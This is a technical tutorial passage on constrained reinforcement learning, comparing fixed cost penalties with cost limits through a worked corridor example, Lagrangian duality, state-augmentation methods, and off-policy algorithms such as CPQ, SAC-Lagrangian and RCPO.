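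But the agent also visits less of its environment. In a two-dimensional maze with lava, a random agent that can walk through the lava spreads out widely, while one whose episode ends when it touches the lava mostly stays near the start. Sun and colleagues regard this as the main obstacle to using TD3 directly. They add a learned input called a context variable, borrowed from methods for switching between tasks, which helps the policy generalise to states it has rarely visited. They report faster learning and better final performance than with methods that solve the constrained problem directly.

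If a task permits some cost, the episode should end only when the agent has used up its cost budget, so the state must include the remaining budget. In their experiments, Sun and colleagues avoided tracking it by treating the budget as zero. They acknowledge that this fails in environments where no policy can do the task without some cost.

### Dropping next-state values that exceed a cost threshold

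Ending the episode requires control over how the agent collects its data. In offline learning, the data are a fixed set of past transitions, for instance from human drivers, and the agent cannot try anything out. Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021), in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, apply a similar cut inside the target. Their method, CPQ, trains a reward critic and a cost critic, and uses the cost critic as a filter:

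y = r + γ · 1[Q_c(s′, a′) ≤ l] · Q_r(s′, a′)

The bracket equals 1 if the predicted cost is at most the limit l, and 0 otherwise. Suppose r = 1, γ = 0.99, the limit is 10 and the reward critic predicts 50 for the next step. The target is then 50.5 if the predicted cost is 9, but only 1 if it is 11. The actor's objective contains the same filter, so actions with a predicted cost above the limit get a value of zero. Xu and colleagues assume that rewards are never negative. With negative rewards, that zero could be higher than the value of an allowed action.

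In offline learning, both critics are also unreliable for actions that do not occur in the data. CPQ therefore treats unfamiliar actions as unsafe. Before the main training, a separate network learns which actions are typical of the data in each state. When the actor proposes an atypical action, training raises the action's predicted cost towards 1.5 times the limit, and the filter then removes it.

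Xu and colleagues argue that keeping the policy close to the data conflicts with limiting its cost when the data contain unsafe behaviour, because a policy that imitates the data also imitates the violations. Removing all unsafe episodes would resolve the conflict, but it would also discard useful high-reward transitions. They also tried subtracting the weighted cost from the reward value when updating the actor. This worked badly because deliberately raising the costs of unfamiliar actions also raises the costs of familiar actions that resemble them.

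In their own tests, CPQ outperformed every method they compared it with. It did less well in a much broader comparison by Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026). *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* tested CPQ on 38 tasks with a cost limit of 10 per episode, using three random seeds and 20 test episodes per seed. The table gives the averages for CPQ, for a policy that imitates the safe episodes in the data, and for QPT, the method the paper introduces. Returns are scaled so that 0 is the lowest recorded for the task and 1 is the highest, and costs are multiples of the limit.

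| Task group | CPQ: return / cost | Imitating safe episodes: return / cost | QPT: return / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gymnasium (21 tasks) | 0.24 / 3.45 | 0.36 / 0.74 | 0.42 / 0.69 |
| Bullet Safety Gym (8 tasks) | 0.39 / 0.29 | 0.58 / 0.44 | 0.62 / 0.60 |
| MetaDrive, simulated driving (9 tasks) | −0.05 / 0.10 | 0.36 / 0.13 | 0.71 / 0.84 |

CPQ exceeded the cost limit on 11 of the 21 Safety Gymnasium tasks and on none of the others. On PointButton1 it earned a high return of 0.69 at 3.2 times the permitted cost, and on CarButton2 its cost was 12.5 times the limit. On the velocity task for Ant, it incurred no cost but its return was −1.01, while QPT reached 0.99 within the limit. CPQ's return was negative on all nine driving tasks. Hu and colleagues cite CarGoal1 and CarGoal2 as cases of high reward with serious violations, but CPQ's returns there were only 0.33 and 0.10, so PointButton1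 is a better example.

Hu and colleagues compare CPQ with their own method, so the comparison may favor theirs. But CPQ also had lower returns in every group than plain imitation of safe episodes, which uses no critics.

The all-or-nothing filter is a plausible cause of both kinds of failure, though Hu and colleagues did not test this explanation. A slight underestimate by the cost critic can leave a dangerous action with its full reward value, while a slight overestimate can reduce a good action's value to zero. When the critic puts every available action above the limit, the actor's objective is zero throughout, so it provides no direction for updating the actor.

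### Staying close to a policy known to be safe

Each of these methods needs some experience of violations, real or simulated, to learn which actions to avoid. Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026) try to learn without such experience in *Safe-Support Q-Learning*. They assume the designer already has a behaviour policy π_b that never leaves the safe states, such as a conventional controller with some randomness added. This policy can be far from optimal, but it must vary enough to explore the safe region.

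An agent that only ever sees safe transitions has no evidence that anything else is dangerous, and its critic may assign high values to actions it has never tried. Lim and colleagues therefore pull the target towards the behaviour policy. For a task with a finite set of actions, it becomes:

y = r + γβ ln Σ π̃_b(a′ | s′) exp(Q(s′, a′)/β)

The sum runs over all next actions, and β sets how strongly the behaviour policy influences the result. The policy π̃_b is a smoothed copy of π_b that gives every action at least a small probability. When β is very small, the expression approaches the highest next value, as in ordinary Q-learning. When β is very large, it approaches the average next value under the behaviour policy.

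Suppose the behaviour policy picks one of two actions 99% of the time, and that action has a value of 10. The critic wrongly gives the other action a value of 20. Ordinary Q-learning would use 20 in the target, while the new expression gives about 15.4 at β = 1 and 10.2 at β = 10. The correction therefore works only if β is large compared with the critic's errors, but a large β also keeps the agent from improving much on the behaviour policy.

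After training the critic, the method derives a policy by multiplying each action's probability under π̃_b by exp(Q/β) and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Because of the smoothing, every action keeps a nonzero probability, so the target discourages unsafe actions without excluding them. The learned policy can even choose an unsafe action more often than the behaviour policy did if the action's estimated value is high enough.

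Lim and colleagues tested the method on two small standard problems with five random seeds. In FrozenLake, where the agent crosses a 16-square grid of ice with holes in it, the method learned faster and more steadily than ordinary Q-learning did from the same behaviour policy. In CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, the method usually kept the pole closer to upright than other methods with similar returns. When the behaviour policy was an imperfect estimate, the agent became overly conservative and earned a low return. Both problems are far simpler than the robot tasks above, and on a hard task a safe and varied behaviour policy may be difficult to obtain.

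### From exact values to learned ones

The proofs by Massiani and colleagues and by Thomas and colleagues compare exact optimal values. A neural critic only estimates these values, and it uses the same parameters for safe and unsafe states, so fitting a very large negative value to unsafe states also changes its estimates for safe ones. Massiani and colleagues say their analysis does not hold in this case, and they leave open whether any finite penalty would be enough.

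In the example with rewards between 0 and 1, all safe policies have values between 0 and 100. If a critic's typical error is 1% of the full range it has to fit, the error is about 1.1 at H = 10, which still leaves most differences between safe actions visible. At H = 500 it is about 152, which is more than the difference between the best and worst safe policies. Training makes this worse, because a critic that minimises squared error corrects each estimate in proportion to its error. An error of 15,000 at a violation therefore has 1,500 times as much weight in the parameter update as an error of 10 elsewhere.

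A large penalty can also teach the agent to do nothing. Suppose an attempt at the task is worth 100 if it succeeds and leads to an unsafe state if it fails, while standing still is worth 0. Ignoring delays, the attempt is worthwhile at H = 10 if it fails less than 90% of the time. That threshold falls to 37% at H = 100 and 0.7% at H = 500. An inexperienced agent fails far more often than 0.7% of the time, so its critic correctly rates standing still as the better choice for the current policy. The agent then stops trying and never learns the skill that would make the attempt safe. In MacGlashan and colleagues' experiments, the two-legged robot got stuck in much the same way for a while, standing still early in training.

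In a random environment, every action, including doing nothing, may carry some small risk of failure. If so, no policy is strictly safe and the viability kernel is empty. Massiani and colleagues expect that penalising failure would then make the agent's policy worse, and recommend setting a limit on the risk instead.

Where a strict ban makes sense, they expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice. They also advise designers to penalise the earliest detectable sign that failure has become unavoidable. If a designer can detect an unrecoverable skid 10 steps after the mistake, instead of waiting 500 steps for the crash, the required penalty C falls from 151 to 0.11.

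## What a cost limit can express that a fixed price cannot

Many tasks permit some cost, and for these a prohibitive penalty enforces more safety than they require. The CMDP instead sets a limit d on the expected cost. Even in the corridor, this limit is not equivalent to a well-chosen penalty weight.

Suppose the designer limits the expected discounted cost at the junction to 0.27. The short route returns 8.10 at a discounted cost of 0.90, and the long route returns 4.78 at no cost. An agent that takes the short route with probability p has an expected cost of 0.90p, so the limit allows p to be at most 0.3. At p = 0.3, the expected return is 0.3 × 8.10 + 0.7 × 4.78 ≈ 5.78, and no policy within the limit has a higher expected return.

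No penalty weight reliably produces this mixture, because the agent switches routes at a weight of 3.69, where all mixtures score equally. At lower weights it incurs more than three times the permitted cost, and at higher weights it earns about 1.0 less return than the limit allows.

### The Lagrangian and the dual problem

Write J_r(π) for the expected discounted return of a policy π and J_c(π) for its expected discounted cost. The Lagrangian combines them with the limit:

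L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d)

Here λ ≥ 0 is the multiplier. For any given λ, the term λd is constant, so maximising the Lagrangian produces the same policy as a fixed penalty weight of λ. The constrained problem differs only in how λ is set.

If a fixed policy exceeds the cost limit, the Lagrangian falls without bound as λ grows. If the policy respects the limit, the smallest value the Lagrangian can take over λ is the policy's return. Choosing the policy with the highest of these smallest values therefore solves the constrained problem.

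The dual problem reverses the order, first maximizing the Lagrangian over policies at a fixed multiplier, D(λ) = max L(π, λ), and then minimizing D(λ) over λ. Every D(λ) is an upper bound on the best return within the limit, because any policy within the limit has a Lagrangian at least as high as its return. The duality gap is the difference between the lowest of these bounds and the best return within the limit.

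For the corridor, D(λ) = max(8.10 − 0.90λ, 4.78) + 0.27λ. It equals 8.10 at λ = 0, 6.84 at λ = 2, 5.78 at λ = 3.69 and 6.13 at λ = 5. The minimum of 5.78 matches the return of the 30% mixture, so the gap is zero.

At the optimum, a further condition holds, known as complementary slackness:

λ* (J_c(π*) − d) = 0

The multiplier λ* is zero unless the policy uses up the whole limit. With a limit of 1.0, the agent could take the short route every time, so λ* would be 0. When the limit binds, λ* measures how much return the agent would gain, per unit of cost, if the limit were slightly higher. Raising the limit from 0.27 to 0.28 lets the agent take the short route on 31% of trips instead of 30%, which adds 0.037 to its return, or 3.69 per unit of cost.

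In the corridor, λ* is 3.69 for every limit between 0 and 0.90. At that multiplier all mixtures maximise the Lagrangian, and only complementary slackness selects the one whose cost equals the limit, here d = 0.27. Training an agent on r − λc does not impose this condition, because d does not appear in the reward.

### Why the gap is zero

The return is not a linear function of the policy's probabilities. Suppose an agent must pass through two doors in a row to reach a goal. One policy always goes through both doors and another always stays where it is, so on average they reach the goal half the time. A policy that averages their probabilities goes through each door half the time, so it reaches the goal only a quarter of the time.

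The difficulty disappears if the unknowns are visit frequencies instead of probabilities. Let ρ(s, a) be the expected number of times that the agent takes action a in state s, with a visit after t steps counted as γ^t. The constrained problem is then to choose ρ so as to:

maximise Σ ρ(s, a) r(s, a) subject to Σ ρ(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ d

The frequencies must also be non-negative and consistent with the environment. For each state s′, with μ(s′) as the probability of starting there, this means:

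Σ_a ρ(s′, a) = μ(s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} P(s′ | s, a) ρ(s, a)

The objective and all the conditions are linear in ρ, so this is a linear programme. Its solution gives a policy that chooses each action in proportion to that action's frequency in the state. In the example with the doors, averaging the frequencies gives a policy that passes the first door half the time and, once through it, always passes the second. It reaches the goal on half its trips, as it should. In the corridor, the solution visits the hazard with a discounted frequency of 0.27, exactly the limit.

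The 1994 paper *Denumerable constrained Markov decision processes and finite approximations* derives such a programme for discounted problems with countably many states. Altman later showed that, under suitable conditions, the programme and its dual have the same value.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) prove the result for continuous states and actions in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, under two main conditions. The rewards and costs must be bounded, and at least one policy must satisfy every constraint with some margin, which is Slater's condition. Their proof takes the best policies for two different limits and averages their visit frequencies. Some policy has these average frequencies, and its return and cost are midway between those of the other two. The plot of the best return against the limit therefore never dips below a straight line between two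 of its points, which, together with Slater's condition, makes the duality gap zero.

The corridor meets Slater's condition because the long route has a cost of 0, which is below the limit of 0.27. A limit of zero never meets the condition, since costs cannot be negative. Finite linear programmes have no duality gap even with a limit of zero, but the theorem does not cover that limit in larger problems.

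The theorem also assumes that the agent can use any policy. TD3's actor is deterministic, so within the limit of 0.27 it can only take the long route and earn 4.78. The dual value is still 5.78, which leaves a gap of about 1.0. Paternain and colleagues show that a sufficiently flexible class of policies keeps the dual value close to the unrestricted optimum. If rewards and costs are at most 1, the multiplier is 1 and γ = 0.99, a class that can match every policy to within 0.01 loses at most 2 out of a maximum possible return of 100. They acknowledge that most neural policies are not this flexible, because they output only the mean of a distribution and sometimes its variance.

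Their own test used a grid with a short path over an unsafe bridge and a longer one over a safe bridge. The agent had to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. When a shortest-path algorithm found the exact best policy for each multiplier, the gap almost disappeared. The gap widened when groups of neighbouring cells had to share one action rule, and with the largest groups the agent could not learn the task.

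Uncertainty about the environment can create a duality gap even for unrestricted policies. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) constructs an example in which the cost limit must hold for a range of transition probabilities. The gap is positive in this example and falls to zero when the range shrinks to a single value. With a range, the worst-case transition probabilities can differ between policies, so cost is no longer linear in one set of visit frequencies.

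### A route that no weight selects

The corridor could also have a third route that brushes the edge of the hazard on the second step, for a cost of 0.3. Its discounted return is 5.0 and its discounted cost is 0.27, so its combined value is 5.0 − 0.27λ. This exceeds the long route's 4.78 only at weights below about 0.8, and the short route's 8.10 − 0.90λ only at weights above about 4.9. No weight satisfies both conditions, so an agent with a fixed weight never chooses the third route.

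In multi-objective optimisation, the term for such a solution is "unsupported". No single route has both a higher return and a lower cost than the third route, but the 30% mixture returns 5.78 at the same expected cost. If the third route returned 6.0, it would beat the mixture and be the best choice for any weight between 3.33 and 4.51.

With the original return of 5.0, the CMDP does not select the third route either, because it limits only the expected cost, not how the cost varies between trips. A designer may still prefer the third route, which costs 0.27 on every trip, while the mixture costs nothing on seven trips out of ten and 0.90 on the other three. To select it, the designer has to forbid random choices or limit the cost of each trip.

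The mixture needs little randomness. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that a discounted problem with M constraints has an optimal policy that uses at most M more actions than a deterministic one. With one constraint, the agent has to randomise between two actions in at most one state, which in the corridor is the junction. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* shows that limits on the long-run average cost similarly require randomness in at most as many states as there are constraints.

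### How an entropy bonus makes mixtures reachable

SAC rewards randomness, and this turns the sudden switch between routes into a gradual one. Suppose the agent receives an entropy bonus with temperature α for its choice at the junction and nowhere else. The best policy then chooses each route with a probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the route's combined value. With the two original routes, the odds of the short one are:

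p / (1 − p) = exp[(8.10 − 0.90λ − 4.78) / α]

At α = 0.2, the share of short trips falls smoothly as the weight rises.

| Penalty weight λ | Short trips without bonus | Short trips at α = 0.2 | Discounted cost at α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 100% | 96% | 0.86 |
| 3.5 | 100% | 70% | 0.63 |
| 3.69 | any share | 50% | 0.45 |
| 3.87 | 0% | 30% | 0.27 |
| 4.0 | 0% | 20% | 0.18 |
| 4.5 | 0% | 2% | 0.02 |

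A weight of about 3.87 now gives the 30% mixture, and the reward has a single best policy. The weight still has to be accurate, because if it is 0.1 too low, the agent takes the short route on 40% of trips and exceeds the limit by a third. At α = 0.02, raising the weight by about 0.04 is enough to cut the share of short-route trips from 70% to 30%.

A higher temperature makes the weight easier to set, but it also adds randomness wherever the bonus applies. SAC applies the bonus at every step, including steps where only one action is sensible. The agent would also rarely take the third route, choosing it on about 1% of trips at α = 0.2 and a weight of 3.87.

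### The monitoring problem

The tie in the corridor occurs at a single switching point, but the same difficulty arises in more ordinary tasks. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes one in which an agent has to watch two regions, R₁ and R₂, connected by a central region R₀. From R₀ the agent must move to R₁ or R₂, and from either of these it can stay or go back to R₀. It must spend at least a third of its time in R₁ and at least a third in R₂, and otherwise as much time as possible in R₀. These requirements are minimum levels instead of cost limits, which only changes a sign in the Lagrangian.

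An agent that chooses between its two available moves with equal probability in every region spends a third of its time in each, which solves the problem. If prices replace the requirements, a step in R₀ earns 1, a step in R₁ earns λ₁ and a step in R₂ earns λ₂. If both prices are below 1, the agent returns to R₀ whenever it can and spends half its time there, so at least one of the other regions gets less than a third. If the higher price is above 1, the agent goes to the region with that price and never leaves. If both prices equal 1, every step earns the same and all policies tie, including one that never visits R₂.

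The duality theorem still holds here. The dual problem yields the correct multipliers, 1 and 1, and the correct optimal value, a third of the time in R₀. However, these multipliers are not enough to recover the optimal policy. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the constrained optimum is always among the policies that maximise the weighted reward at the best multipliers. If only one policy maximises it, that policy is the constrained optimum, but if several do, the weighted reward does not determine which of them meets the requirements.

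Such ties should be common, because a constrained MDP often needs a random policy. The weighted reward defines an MDP without constraints, which always has a deterministic optimal policy, so at the best multipliers some deterministic policy must score as highly as the random one.

### Making the multiplier part of the state

The remedy that Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose is to give the agent the current multipliers as an additional input and to keep changing them while it acts. During training, the agent learns a policy π(s, λ) that maximises the weighted reward for every multiplier in a range. During use, the multipliers start at zero and change after every T₀ steps. For a single cost limit, with c̄ as the average cost per step over those T₀ steps and d̄ as the permitted average, the rule is:

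λ ← max(0, λ + η (c̄ − d̄))

The multiplier rises while the agent's cost is above the limit and falls while it is below, so its current value depends on past violations. The step size η sets how fast the multiplier changes.

The same rule can update the multiplier after each trip through the corridor. A short trip has a safety cost of 0.90 and raises the multiplier by 0.63η, while a long one lowers it by 0.27η. The agent takes the short route when the multiplier is below 3.69 and the long one when it is above. The increases and decreases balance when the agent makes three short trips for every seven long ones, which gives the 30% mixture without any random choice.

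Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that, with probability one, the resulting behaviour meets every requirement in the long run. Its average reward falls short of the optimum by an amount proportional to η. The proof assumes bounded rewards, unbiased estimates of the averages, and the existence of a policy that satisfies every requirement with some margin. The guarantee covers the whole sequence of actions, and it no longer holds if the designer fixes the multiplier and deploys the policy for that value.

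In the monitoring experiment, T₀ was 10 and η was 0.5, so a multiplier reaches 1 once the agent is 20 steps behind on its visits to a region. The agent switched between staying in R₁ and leaving it at once. Neither behaviour meets the requirements by itself, but over the whole run the agent spent a third of its time in R₁. An ordinary policy trained while the multipliers changed took roughly 8,000 batches of ten steps to relearn its behaviour after one multiplier had passed 1, and the violations grew larger in the meantime.

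Another test of the method used a plane with four regions in which the agent had to spend 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time. All 100 runs of 200,000 steps met these requirements. The task had no separate reward to maximise, so the results are evidence that the method satisfies constraints, but not that it earns a high return.

### Making the spent budget part of the state

Long-run averages leave open how much cost any single run incurs. Limiting each run requires a policy that reacts to the cost so far, since a robot with an untouched budget can take a risk that it must avoid once the budget is gone. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, track the remaining budget as an extra state variable z. It starts at d and changes at every step:

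z′ = (z − c) / γ

Dividing by γ rescales the remaining budget z to match the discounting at the next step, so the same rule applies at every step. Once z falls below zero, the agent receives −n instead of its reward at every later step. As n grows, the optimal values approach those of a problem in which the total cost must stay within the budget with probability one.

In the corridor with three routes and a budget of 0.27, z is 0.3 after the first step. On the third route, the cost of 0.3 reduces z to exactly 0, which is allowed. On the short route, the cost of 1 reduces z to −0.78, and the agent also loses the reward at the goal. The best policy now takes the third route, with a return of 5.0. Limiting the cost of every trip instead of the average cost therefore lowers the best return by 0.78.

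The method changes the environment rather than the algorithm, so it works with both on-policy and off-policy learning. Sootla and colleagues combined it with SAC and two on-policy algorithms to swing up a pendulum while mostly avoiding certain angles. In five training runs, with 100 test runs for each policy, all three combinations stayed within the budget every time, while versions of the same algorithms with a multiplier sometimes exceeded it. A test of this size could miss a violation that occurs once in several hundred runs. On a Safety Gym task with the Point robot, a few runs with the method exceeded the budget.

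In an experiment with a double pendulum, policies trained with a limit on average cost concentrated on the task from some starting positions and on safety from others. The average cost was acceptable, but individual runs far exceeded the limit. When Sootla and colleagues kept the penalty but hid the remaining budget from the agent, the agent became too cautious, left much of the budget unused and did worse at the task.

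Raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs over budget, but the number rose again when n was 10,000 or more. Sootla and colleagues attribute the increase to numerical problems, since the ordinary signals in this task lie between 0 and 1.

*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) adds the cost accumulated so far to the state and shows that the form of the penalty determines the kind of constraint. An infinite penalty for exceeding the cost limit constrains the cost of every run. A constant penalty for each run that exceeds the limit constrains the probability of exceeding it. A penalty proportional to the excess constrains the expected excess. The paper links this last constraint to conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean cost over the worst outcomes (the worst 5%, for example), though the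 expected excess over a fixed threshold is a different quantity.

These results show that each finite penalty corresponds to some permitted probability or excess, but a designer who wants a particular one may find no penalty that yields it. In the corridor with its two original routes, behaviour still switches suddenly, from overspending on every trip when the constant penalty is below 3.32 to never overspending when it is higher. Jiang and colleagues also give penalty thresholds above which a policy is certain to respect a limit on expected cost or on the probability of overspending, but that policy may be far more cautious than the limit requires. In their experiments, they lowered the penalty by 5% whenever no recent episode had reached the limit, and they note that its starting value and lower bound may need tuning for each environment.

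Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, use a running total of this kind to enforce an average limit. Their penalty for one more unit of cost is zero while the agent is within its allowance, then rises with the accumulated violation up to a fixed maximum. The reward function never changes, so it doesn't disturb the value estimates as a changing multiplier does. For finite problems, they prove that the lost reward and the total violation both grow only in proportion to √T over T steps, apart from logarithmic factors. However, the number of calculations grows with T^2.5. For a million steps, this factor alone is 10¹⁵, so the algorithm is mainly of theoretical interest.

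| Added to the state | Penalty | What the method limits |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier (Calvo-Fullana and colleagues) | Current multiplier times the cost | Long-run average |
| Remaining budget (Sootla and colleagues) | −n replaces the reward once the budget is overspent | Total cost of every run, for large n |
| Cost so far (Jiang and colleagues) | Infinite, constant or proportional to the excess | Every run, probability of overspending, or expected excess |
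| Accumulated violation (Yu and colleagues) | Rises with the violation up to a maximum | Long-run average |

All these methods enlarge the state, so the critic has more to learn. Sootla and colleagues therefore expect a plain multiplier to need less data. Their method also does nothing to prevent violations during training.

### When to set a price and when to set a limit

A fixed price suits harm that has a known value in units of reward, such as the broken items in the warehouse. The price penalizes every unit of cost, whereas a limit lets the agent use its whole allowance for trivial gains. If the detour in the corridor takes only one extra step, the long route returns 7.29. An agent with a limit of 0.27 still crosses the hazard on 30% of trips, which raises its average return by 0.24. An agent with a penalty weight of 2 always takes the detour.

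A fixed price also always leads to some policy, while a cost limit can be impossible to meet. If it is, no finite multiplier solves the dual problem, so the designer needs some idea of the lowest cost any policy can achieve before setting the limit.

A limit is the better choice when something outside the task, such as a regulation or a maintenance budget, sets the permitted amount of harm. It also keeps its meaning when the reward changes, which makes it more practical where the reward scale is arbitrary. If the goal becomes worth 100 instead of 10, the best policy within the limit still takes the short route on 30% of trips, while the price corresponding to that limit rises tenfold.

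The designer must then decide whether the limit applies to the average or to each run. An average is adequate for harm that adds up, such as wear on a machine. Jiang and colleagues give the example of an electric car that must reach a charging station. Here the limit must apply to each run, because arriving with charge to spare on one trip does not make up for running out on the next.

A designer can also combine a fixed penalty with a cost limit by training on r − λc under the limit. With λ = 2 and a limit of 0.27, the agent in the corridor avoids the hazard whenever the detour is a single step. If the goal is worth 100 and the detour is long, the penalty is too small to deter the agent, but the limit still restricts it to crossing the hazard on at most 30% of trips.

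## Separate cost critics and an adjustable multiplier

In the corridor, simple arithmetic gives the right multiplier, but a robot has to find it during training, while its policy and value estimates are still changing. The usual off-policy method trains separate critics for reward and cost, combines them only when updating the actor, and adjusts the multiplier throughout training. The SAC version is called SAC-Lagrangian (SAC-Lag), and the TD3 version is called TD3-Lagrangian (TD3-Lag).

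### One round of updates

Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026), in *SGPC*, describe the standard form of both algorithms before adding to them. SAC-Lag has an actor, two reward critics and one cost critic. It draws a batch of transitions (s, a, r, c, s′) from the replay buffer and first trains the reward critics towards SAC's usual target:

y_r = r + γ [min(Q_r1(s′, a′), Q_r2(s′, a′)) − α log π(a′ | s′)]

The cost critic has a simpler target:

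y_c = c + γ Q_c(s′, a′)

Both targets take a′ from the current actor. The entropy bonus appears only in the reward target, because randomness is not itself a harm. Suppose a robot enters a hazard zone with r = 0.5 and c = 1, the lower reward estimate at the next state is 20, and the cost estimate there is 3. With γ = 0.99 and no entropy bonus, the reward target is 20.3 and the cost target is 3.97, regardless of the multiplier.

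The multiplier λ enters when the algorithm updates the actor, which learns to maximise:

E[min(Q_r1(s, a), Q_r2(s, a)) − λ Q_c(s, a) − α log π(a | s)]

Suppose steering slightly further left would lower the predicted reward by 0.3 and the predicted cost by 0.2. This change would lower the actor's objective by 0.1 at λ = 1 and raise it by 0.1 at λ = 2. The actor therefore starts to steer further left once λ passes 1.5, without any change in the critics.

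The last update adjusts the multiplier itself:

λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_c − d))

J_c is the current policy's expected cost, d is the limit and η is the step size. The rule is gradient descent on the Lagrangian, whose slope in λ is d − J_c. Step sizes are typically tiny; Liu and colleagues use η = 0.00001 for velocity tasks and 0.0000005 for navigation. If the cost stayed 10 units above the limit, the plain rule would need 10,000 updates to raise λ by 1 in the velocity tasks and 200,000 in navigation.

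TD3-Lag has no entropy terms, and its actor maximises Q_r(s, π(s)) − λQ_c(s, π(s)) using only one of the two reward critics.

Many implementations also divide the actor's objective by 1 + λ, so that the weights on reward and cost add up to 1. At λ = 9, for example, reward has a weight of 0.1 and cost has a weight of 0.9. The division doesn't change which policy is best for a given λ, but it prevents a large multiplier from producing huge updates to the actor. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for a safe reinforcement learning software library, shows this division for PPO, and Liu and colleagues use it in their own method.

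### Where the cost estimate comes from

The most direct way to estimate J_c for the multiplier rule is from the cost of finished episodes. OmniSafe's PPO example averages the logged episode costs and compares the result with the limit. This average contains no critic error and has the same units as a per-episode limit.

The average cost of recent episodes is noisy, however. When Liu and colleagues tested SAC-Lag on CarGoal1, the cost per episode averaged 25.9 with a standard deviation of 25.5. An average over ten such episodes would have a standard error of about 8, a third of the limit of 25. Ten episodes also take 10,000 steps, and an off-policy agent may update its actor thousands of times in that time, so the average covers many different policies. It also includes costs caused by exploration noise, so a TD3 agent's multiplier could rise even if its noise-free policy were safe.

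The alternative is to estimate J_c with the cost critic. In the equations of Liu and colleagues, J_c is the average of Q_c(s, π(s)) over states from the replay buffer. This gives a new estimate for the current actor at every update, but any bias in the critic directly affects the multiplier. For example, if the true discounted cost is 3.0, the limit is 2.5 and the critic predicts 2.0, λ falls even though the agent is exceeding the limit.

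The states in the buffer are another source of error. The CMDP limits the cost from the start of an episode, but the buffer holds states from every stage of many episodes, including some that only earlier, riskier policies would reach. If many of these states are close to hazards, J_c is too high for the current policy. Liu and colleagues also use the same symbol d for the per-episode limit and the discounted limit, although their limit of 25 per episode would be about 2.5 when discounted with their γ of 0.99.

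To reduce the critic's bias, Liu and colleagues calculate a correction ĝ, the critic's average estimate over a batch minus the average discounted cost of the latest episodes. If the critic's average is 1.8 and the episodes' average is 2.6, ĝ is −0.8, and subtracting it raises every cost estimate by 0.8. They apply the correction when they search for safer actions, but not when they update the multiplier. They call it a heuristic because the two averages cover different states and different remaining times. A single correction also cannot fix an error that varies between states. If the critic is accurate in four-fifths of the states and 4 units too low in the rest, which are the closest to hazards, ĝ is again −0.8, and the estimates near hazards are still 3.2 units too low after the correction.

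Smoothing the critic's estimates reduces noise but not bias. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a moving average of the estimates over recent batches. If each new batch has a weight of 1%, the average takes 69 updates to reflect half of a sudden change. A designer could also evaluate the critic only at recently stored states, which resemble those the current policy visits, but the estimate would then be based on fewer states.

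### One critic or two when the multiplier changes

An algorithm can also adjust the multiplier while training a single combined critic. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, take this approach with RCPO, whose critic has the target:

y = r − λc + γ V(s′)

Here V(s′) is the estimated combined value of the next state under the current policy. The multiplier follows the rule above, with J_c measured from sampled episodes. RCPO uses the discounted cost only to guide the actor and adjusts the multiplier using the quantity that the designer wants to limit, so it can handle limits that have no Bellman equation, such as a limit on average torque.

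Tessler and colleagues tested RCPO with on-policy algorithms, although it is often cited alongside off-policy methods. They used A2C in a grid world and PPO on six simulated robots. The robots had to keep their average torque below 25% to reduce wear on their motors. The table compares RCPO with two of the four fixed penalty weights in the study.

| Robot | Weight 0.00001: torque / return | Weight 0.1: torque / return | RCPO: torque / return |
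|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 37.4% / 65 | 32.8% / 17 | 24.0% / 73 |
| Walker2d | 28.4% / 3,199 | 13.6% / 824 | 25.2% / 592 |
| Hopper | 31.4% / 1,768 | 15.7% / 866 | 26.0% / 1,139 |
| Humanoid | 28.1% / 617 | 28.5% / 1,152 | 24.3% / 606 |
| HalfCheetah | 40.8% / 2,462 | 13.9% / 0 | 26.7% / 1,547 |
| Ant | 35.9% / 1,234 | 16.6% / 1,012 | 15.2% / 1,032 |

RCPO came close to the torque limit on most robots, though it slightly exceeded it on three. On Walker2d, a fixed weight of 0.1 gave less torque and a higher return than RCPO. The comparison also favors RCPO, because the two fixed weights in the table differ by a factor of 10,000 and a finer search might have found better ones. On Ant, RCPO's torque was almost 10 percentage points below the limit, although the agent without a penalty earned a higher return of 1,313 at 36.7% torque.

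With a fixed multiplier λ and exact critics, a combined critic and two separate critics give the actor the same values, since Q_combined = Q_r − λQ_c. They differ when λ changes. If the combined critic is exact and λ then rises by Δλ, the correct value falls by Δλ·Q_c, but the critic still outputs the old value. Its error is therefore at most |Δλ| times the largest value of Q_c.

Training removes this error slowly. Write the critic's estimate as the correct new value plus an error ε. The next Bellman target is then:

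r − λ_new c + γ [Q_new(s′, a′) + ε(s′, a′)] = Q_new(s, a) + γ ε(s′, a′)

The equation holds on average over next states. Each full sweep, in which every estimate moves to its target, multiplies the largest possible error by γ. It takes about 229 sweeps for this error to fall to a tenth of its initial value at γ = 0.99, compared with 22 at γ = 0.9.

If a robot incurs a cost of 0.1 at every step, Q_c = 10 everywhere at γ = 0.99. When λ rises by 0.5, the combined value is immediately 5 too high, and after 229 sweeps it is still 0.5 too high. If λ instead rises steadily by 0.001 per sweep, the error settles at about 1, and the actor behaves as though λ still had its value from 99 sweeps earlier. This delay comes at a bad time because λ rises when the agent is breaking the limit.

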